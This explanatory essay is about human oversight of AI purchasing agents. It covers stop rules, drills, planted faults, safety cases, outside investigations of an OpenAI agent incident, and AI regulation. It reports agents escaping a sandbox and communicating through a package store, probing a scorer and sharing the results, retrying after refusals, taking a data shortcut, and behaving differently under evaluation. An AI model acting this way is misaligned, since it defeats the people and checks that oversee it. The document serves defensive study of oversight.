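On 27 June, OpenAI's responders let a run continue after tracing a serious alert to it. Since the attack, OpenAI has expected responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts.

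Under the rule OpenAI published in August, people still have to order a pause when issues are unresolved, although the news site CyberScoop reported that the pause would be automatic. At the time, OpenAI was still working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page. The lack of an automatic pause may have mattered in the sandbox escape of 20 September, when the run allegedly went on for two hours even though a person was already reviewing the alert. If that is right, either the rule did not cover the case or people did not follow it.

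Even if everyone follows the rule, notification and review can take an hour in total. In that time the retailer's agents could spend $1.2 million under their individual limits, or $300,000 under the group cap. A safer approach is to have software pause the agent as soon as the alert goes off and let an employee lift the pause.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's engineers were concerned that false alarms would make the self-driving car they were developing brake hard for no reason. They therefore had the system hold back its braking for one second when it detected an emergency, so that it could verify the hazard or the person in the driver's seat could take over. On 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

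| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The sensors detect the pedestrian, and the system takes her for a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The system switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system recognises an emergency and holds back its braking without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 seconds before | The system starts a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |
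| 0.02 seconds before | The operator starts to steer |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during tests because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When British researchers recreated the situation with a crash dummy, the same model with its standard braking either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber's system braked less hard than Volvo's, and did not brake hard at all if it calculated that it could no longer prevent the crash. In the last seconds, only the operator could have prevented the crash.

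The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, enough to prevent the crash even without an alert from the car.

But it depended on one person staying attentive on a loop that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to watch it less closely, which researchers call *automation complacency*. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. The company had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed the videos of the remaining one. Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee agents can become "moral crumple zones", who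 take the blame for harm they were poorly placed to prevent.

The retailer would repeat Uber's mistake if it switched off the gate's test for duplicate orders because the test caused delays and an employee was watching anyway. An employee can add to an automatic check, but is a poor replacement for one that has to act within seconds or run all night.

### Contradictory orders over Überlingen

A stop can also fail when two authorities give opposite orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend if their planes are about to collide.

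The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the contradiction, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller soon repeated his instruction. The DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

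The controller in Zurich was working alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled both the visual collision warning on his display and the main telephone system, and the backup telephones did not work because somebody had programmed them incorrectly. A controller in Germany saw a warning on his own screen and tried three times to call him but could not get through.

Both crews acted as they had been trained. The Russian aircraft's manual put controllers' instructions first and called TCAS an additional instrument, while the DHL manual followed clear American guidance to obey TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. These flaws were especially dangerous because TCAS gives the two aircraft coordinated instructions, which only work as intended if both crews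 follow them.

The investigators concluded that a TCAS instruction to climb or descend has the highest priority. TCAS issues one only when other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and there may be no time to discuss it with a controller. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, now also puts TCAS ahead of the controller, according to *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website.

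TCAS gets precedence over people because it measures the other aircraft's position directly and has to act within seconds, and those reasons don't apply to every machine. The retailer usually has more time, and waiting is usually safe, so it can use a simpler rule in which an order to stop overrides an order to continue, whoever or whatever gives it. Suppose the gate suspends coffee orders at 11 pm and the purchasing manager phones to have them resumed because a discount ends at midnight. Under this rule, the suspension stands until a named person outside the purchasing department lifts it, so a junior employee doesn't have to decide within an hour whom to obey.

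The rule would need to change for work where a pause is dangerous. For example, a hospital whose agents order blood would have to decide in advance who takes over ordering when the agents stop.

### How well people work as the last check

Programmers seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without their approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

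Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent rather than stopped overseeing it. That is plausible, but many of the interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The data do not show how often users interrupted a harmful action in time. They also date from late 2025 and early 2026, before Claude Code's automatic gate became the default.

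Human involvement falls as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's service for software developers, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, but only 67% of tool calls for complex tasks. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, and the model lacked information about some of the safeguards that customers use.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The retailer should prefer agents that do this. But an agent stops to ask only when it detects its own uncertainty, so the retailer still needs independent checks.

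Asking people to approve only irreversible actions would reduce the burden. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, the retailer's agents would still make 3,840 irreversible calls a day, and approving them at one minute each would take 64 hours. For this to be practical, the retailer would first have to make more of its agents' actions reversible.

Passi and Singh argue that people need more than a pause button to oversee an agent. They also have to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, companies put more effort into ways to intervene than into helping people understand the agent and see its work well enough to intervene usefully, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

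Showing people everything does not solve this. In one experiment, five agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Checking only the result isn't enough either. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory testing agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies walked with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly's data for all of them. By chance, that fly was close to the average, so the result passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent did the work. Similarly, one of the retailer's agents could recommend a fair price after looking at one supplier instead of twelve, and an employee who looked only at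 the price would approve it.

An agent's explanation can mislead an employee as well as a monitor, and Passi and Singh warn that its errors are often hard to detect. The approval screen should therefore show facts from the gate first, such as current stock, goods on order and the last price paid.

The people who take over may also lack the skill to do the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. A buyer who has not negotiated a coffee contract for two years may no longer recognise a bad one. The retailer could have its buyers handle some purchases each month without an agent. This would take some staff time, but the retailer would have people who can take over when the agents stop.

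These weaknesses are a reason to ask people for fewer decisions, but not to stop asking them. Willison agrees that Claude Code's automatic gate is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses some dangerous actions. People also know things that aren't recorded anywhere, such as that a supplier's owner has just died or a shop is about to close. Passi and Singh think human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes.

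Human approval seems most likely to work for large, infrequent decisions, when the person has time to think and loses nothing by refusing. This fits the behavior of Claude Code users, who reject whole plans far more often than single requests. Under the lower order caps, the retailer's employee would get about four referrals an hour, and could spend ten minutes on each and still have time for other work.

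Each referral should also include a deadline for the decision and a default if nobody answers. If nobody answers about a payment to a new bank account, the payment should not go out. For a product about to run out, the default could be to buy a week's supply from the usual supplier under the simple reordering rule.

### Before the agents start again

OpenAI's restart in early July shows that passing a few checks doesn't establish that a repair works. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package store failed, according to OpenAI's chronology. The hacking tests resumed the next day, and agents reached the internet again about 35 hours after the failed attempts. Three failures were weak evidence that tens of thousands of agents, some of which had already learned to use the store for communication, would also fail.

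Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after a pause of about nine months. By then, it had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and its system kept a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her. Uber also put a second operator back in each car, monitored the operators' attention in real time, and gradually eliminated the one-second delay in braking. The NTSB judged that restoring Volvo's systems reduced the risk, but said only that the changes to operator oversight began to address the problem. Uber had improved both the system that failed and the protections around it, whereas OpenAI's repair in July mainly closed one way through the package store.

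Since the attack, OpenAI has made a separate decision about restarting each kind of work, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review. It has not automatically cleared even lower-risk hacking tests. It also plans to specify who may approve a restart, and the retailer should do the same.

Before restarting, the retailer should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Does it know why the agents had to stop, and has somebody tried to make the same failure happen again?
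- Has it removed what the agents left behind, such as notes to one another, extra logins and open offers?
- Are the monitor, the log and the stop itself working?
- Has somebody outside the purchasing department approved the restart?

The retailer can then restart with only a few agents. Four agents that may each place six orders an hour, at up to $1,000 per order, can spend at most $24,000 an hour, compared with $1.2 million for the full group. If its shelves are emptying, the retailer may have to restart before anyone has found the cause. It should then set the limits low enough that it could afford the same failure again.

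## Testing the checks and having outsiders examine them

Before restarting its agents, the retailer has to know that the monitor, the log and the stop are working. It needs to know this on ordinary days too, because a check that has failed silently looks the same as one that has found no problems, as happened with the alarms at Buncefield.

### Planted faults

A *planted fault* is a fake problem that a tester introduces to see whether a check catches it. The retailer could use these:

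- an invoice from an invented supplier, payable to an account the retailer owns, which the gate should refer to an employee
- a second order for coffee that is already on its way, which the gate should reduce or block
- a refused order that a test agent submits again with another login, which the monitor should flag
- an attempt to change an entry in the log, which the storage service should reject

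It is best to hide fake orders among normal ones, because employees read more carefully when they expect a test, and AI models may change their behaviour too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. Only one or two people outside the purchasing department should know which orders are fake. They should keep a list, so that they can remove the fakes afterwards and nobody dismisses a real alert as a test.

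Someone who is trying to defeat the checks should run some of the tests. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to do this with its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. After a repair, the retailer should repeat the failed test and several variations of it, since the repair may block only the exact case that revealed the problem.

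### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the gate misses each fake invoice with probability *p*. The chance that it catches *n* in a row is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the gate missed 1% of cases, it would have only about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. So if it does catch 300, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the gate misses at most 1%. In general, with no failures in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound falls to 0.1%.

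The bound is the highest miss rate that is reasonably consistent with the tests, and the true rate may be much lower. But the retailer should use the bound when it calculates its risk, because the tests haven't shown that the gate is more reliable than that. If the retailer can accept a gate that misses up to one fake invoice in ten, about 30 tests without a miss are enough.

One miss in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the retailer would need about 474 tests with only one miss to get back to 1%. If the retailer repairs the gate after the miss, the earlier successes came from the old version, so strictly speaking it has to start counting again.

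The tests also have to represent the problems the gate will face. Suppose a tester writes ten fake invoices and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the gate treats all versions of an invoice alike, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as ten. Ten tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate, which is not much use for a gate that handles payments.

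Software can run thousands of tests overnight on a copy of the gate. Employees who review referred orders can't be tested that often, and too many fake orders would tire them and make them worse at the job. The retailer will therefore always know less about how reliable its reviewers are than about how reliable its software is.

### How long a broken check stays broken

Those tests measure how well a working check performs. It may also stop working altogether, for example because a monitor has lost its connection to the log. If a check breaks silently at a steady rate and the retailer tests it at regular intervals, the share of time it is unavailable is about

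failure rate × test interval / 2.

We divide by two because a break is equally likely at any point between tests, so on average it lasts half an interval before somebody finds it. A check that breaks once a year is unavailable about 4% of the time if the retailer tests it monthly, and 0.14% of the time with daily tests.

This matters a good deal when combined with the rule of three. A gate that misses 1% of fake invoices when it works, but is down 4% of the time, fails about 5% of the times the retailer needs it. Running 3,000 tests on the working gate instead of 300 would hardly change that figure. Planting one fault a day would reduce it to about 1.1%.

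The formula assumes that each test finds every break. Suppose the monthly test finds only 80% of them, and the rest go unnoticed until a thorough yearly inspection. The check is then unavailable about 13% of the time, and testing daily instead of monthly reduces this only to about 10%. The retailer would therefore gain more by improving the test than by running it more often.

Testing can also disable a check if somebody leaves it in test mode. At Buncefield, the padlock meant to prevent this was missing. Whoever tests the retailer's gate should therefore confirm afterwards that it is back in normal operation, with its real settings and supplier records.

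### Drills from alert to stop

The retailer can use a drill to find out whether an alert really leads to a stop. A tester plants a serious fault at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, without warning the employee on call, and times each step until the agents have stopped. The result might look like this:

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | 2 minutes |
| The employee on call responds | 11 minutes |
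| The employee decides to stop the agents | 12 minutes |
| The last order in the queue stops | 8 minutes |
| Total | 33 minutes |

At the agents' original limits, the retailer could lose $660,000 in that time, more than the $600,000 it estimated when it assumed a response within half an hour. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a person. If software paused the agents as soon as the alert went off, the total delay would fall to 10 minutes and the possible loss to $200,000.

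A drill should end with an actual stop, because that is the step people are most tempted to skip. The retailer could stop four agents in most drills and all 40 in a few, at a quiet hour. Afterwards, somebody should check for anything still running, such as a sub-agent or a delayed order. Some drills should include a second problem, like an unanswered phone or a login that doesn't work.

The rule of three applies here as well. If ten drills all finish within the time limit, the chance that the next one will overrun could still be as high as 26%. Reducing this bound to 5% would take 59 successful drills, or more than a year of weekly ones. Few companies will do that, so the retailer should not give an agent authority that is safe only if a person responds quickly every time.

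### Agents that adapt and systems that change

Both calculations come from work on equipment that doesn't try to get past its own safeguards. The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the tests, but an agent that keeps trying after a refusal will concentrate on whatever works. Suppose the gate wrongly allows one kind of order in a thousand. A set of 300 random tests has a 74% chance of missing that kind. An agent that tries thousands of variations will probably find it, and can then use it every time.

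A group of agents can search even faster. METR found that some of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face risked failing their own tasks to learn how the scorer worked, and passed the results to the others. If the retailer's agents could share discoveries like this, one agent's success would raise the failure rate for all 40, and their attempts would no longer be independent trials. The retailer can make the search harder by limiting how often an agent may retry and suspending it after a few refused attempts. It then needs to run tests that give a persistent tester as many attempts as a real agent would get.

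Changes to the system also weaken the evidence, because the system may no longer behave as it did when it was tested. When the retailer introduces a new model, it should repeat the tests of every gate and monitor that evaluates the agents' work. When it adds a tool, it should check that the tool's calls pass through the gate and appear in the log. When it grants a new permission, a tester should try to exceed that permission.

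Changes are probably also the main reason why checks break, so a monthly test is badly timed. Suppose the retailer makes 50 changes a year and each has a 2% chance of silently disabling the monitor, which means one break a year on average. With monthly tests, the monitor would be down for about 15 days a year. If a test within an hour of each change finds the break, that falls to about one hour a year. Planting faults daily is still worthwhile, because an AI supplier may change its model without telling anyone, and small exceptions that nobody records as changes also weaken safeguards.

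Some tests don't have to be repeated. The bank's spending limit works the same way whichever model places an order, so the evidence for it remains valid when the retailer installs a new model. A language model that judges the orders needs new tests much more often, and the retailer should include the cost of those tests when it compares the two checks.

### Safety cases

Test results need an argument to connect them to the claim that the agents are safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. The retailer's could begin with the claim that its purchasing agents cannot spend more than $300,000 in any hour while they buy groceries from approved suppliers. This rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

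- Orders can reach suppliers only through the gate. A tester has tried every other login and none could place an order.
- The gate enforces the group cap. It blocked all 300 test orders that would have exceeded it.
- No agent can change the cap. Only two people in the finance department have the login for it, and neither login is stored where agents can read it.

A safety case's main strength is that a critic can attack a particular step. For instance, a reviewer of this one might ask about open offers, which suppliers can accept after the gate has closed. If these offers are binding, the retailer can owe more than $300,000 even though all three supporting claims are true. A safety case also states the conditions under which it holds, so the retailer can tell when it no longer applies. This one covers only groceries, so it would not apply if the agents started to buy medicines.

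AI companies have also begun to use safety cases. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says its new outside assessments complement its own safety cases. Apollo Research will assess four claims for OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

People who set out to show that a system is safe may look only for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, soon after the safety case was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case could have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case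 had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and left many of the hazards open or unclassified.

Repeated decisions to carry on can create a similar habit. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, compares OpenAI's decisions before the July attack with the *normalization of deviance* that sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers repeatedly judged a technical problem to be manageable, and each judgment became a reason to accept the next problem. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to be able to withhold approval for a restart if there isn't enough evidence that the safeguards will hold. The company would also have to record its reasons so that others can examine them.

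The retailer could reduce the danger by having one person write the safety case and another write the strongest case against it. Before testing begins, both should agree on which results would count as failure. This works only if the second person has nothing to lose by showing that the safety case is wrong, which is a reason to bring in someone from outside.

### The terms of METR's investigation

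What an outside investigation can establish depends heavily on its terms, as the investigation of the July attack shows. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI requested one of these, which was whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the attack. OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate.

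Three researchers spent six days working at OpenAI. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. They could question nine OpenAI researchers and ask for datasets, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

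OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and stated that it had not, except where the report notes otherwise. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

AI did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to The Indian Express. The AI analysts were too ready to believe the agents, and they also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

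Critics such as Redwood's Buck Shlegeris object most to the scope. Singh concludes more generally from the case that outside evaluators need time to verify evidence, a remit that covers the company's decisions, and access that the company can't withdraw when it dislikes their conclusions. METR had little time to verify evidence and no remit to examine OpenAI's decisions, and it depended on OpenAI's goodwill for its data and for any future invitation.

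METR defends the exercise as a valuable precedent. OpenAI shared over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted. METR tested their completeness by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the agents that wrote them. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. These are good reasons to value the report, but they don't answer the objection about scope, because even a complete set of transcripts from one week doesn't cover the other weeks.

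The day before METR agreed terms with OpenAI, it published a proposal for broader investigations of serious incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them in depth. They would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. At OpenAI, METR could read complete transcripts and interview staff, but it could not run the main model, and the origin of the behaviour was out of scope.

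### The comparison with air accidents

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, told The Indian Express that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. She sees no reason AI companies should be different.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence, so the company whose aircraft crashed does not decide what investigators may examine. Manufacturers and airlines take part because they know the equipment best, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board decides on the probable cause. The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. Its authority comes largely from publishing them with the evidence, whether or not the companies agree.

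| | METR's investigation | An NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Why the investigators have access | The company invited them | The law requires it |
| Who sets the scope | The company, by agreement | The NTSB |
| Who controls the published findings | METR, subject to the company's redactions | The NTSB |
| Time from incident to report | About six weeks | Often a year or more |

METR's proposal has the advantage in the last row. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that period. METR's proposal deals with this by allowing a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts quickly, while the full one takes weeks or months.

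According to The Straits Times, AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Aircraft makers feel this concern less strongly. The risk of leaks is a reason for secure rooms, company devices and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor, but it is a much weaker reason for letting the company choose the questions.

### Embedded evaluators

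In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

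The terms differ from one evaluator to another:

| Review | Time | Limits on access | What the public will learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Three weeks | Researchers escorted on site, company devices | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research on subversion of safeguards | Six people for four months | OpenAI may withhold some information and chooses which staff they meet | Two reports, and how redactions affect them |
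| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Independent findings |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises these restrictions and adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the team. Mowshowitz is glad that credible outsiders are doing the work at all, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

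Apollo has better publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Payment alone need not bias an evaluator, since companies also pay their financial auditors, but an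 evaluator that could lose a much larger contract has a reason to be lenient.

These assessments give the retailer useful information about the models it rents, but they can't show that its own gate catches duplicate orders or that anyone answers the phone on a Sunday night.

### Legal duties and promises in December 2026

Most of the new rules and promises concern companies that develop advanced AI. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. Companies that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

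An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Buying coffee is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not cover the retailer's purchasing agents, but it would cover an agent that screens its job applicants. Even once the duties apply, for most of the listed uses the maker may assess its own system without an outside examiner.

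In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, but as of December it is still a bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its duties depend on the developer's size and that it targets a handful of companies. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

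State measures such as Illinois SB 315 and California's auditor law are part of that argument. They are about developers of advanced models and people who audit AI, and the retailer is neither.

A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that attack began in a test. It also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and the attack mainly involved an unreleased model.

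In September, Altman and the heads of other large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. A company that ended such a programme would break a promise but face no penalty under the accord.

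This could change after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that both parties are interested in legislation, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because Trump remains president. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster.

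Rules for particular industries can already apply to companies that use agents but don't build them. The SEC's market access rule, for example, covers a broker whatever software places its orders. The retailer has no such rule, so it would have to impose the duty on itself. It could hire an outside tester who reports to the board instead of the purchasing manager, chooses what to test and may examine management's decisions as well as the software. The contract should let the tester tell the board what it wasn't allowed to examine and guarantee the fee whatever the result.
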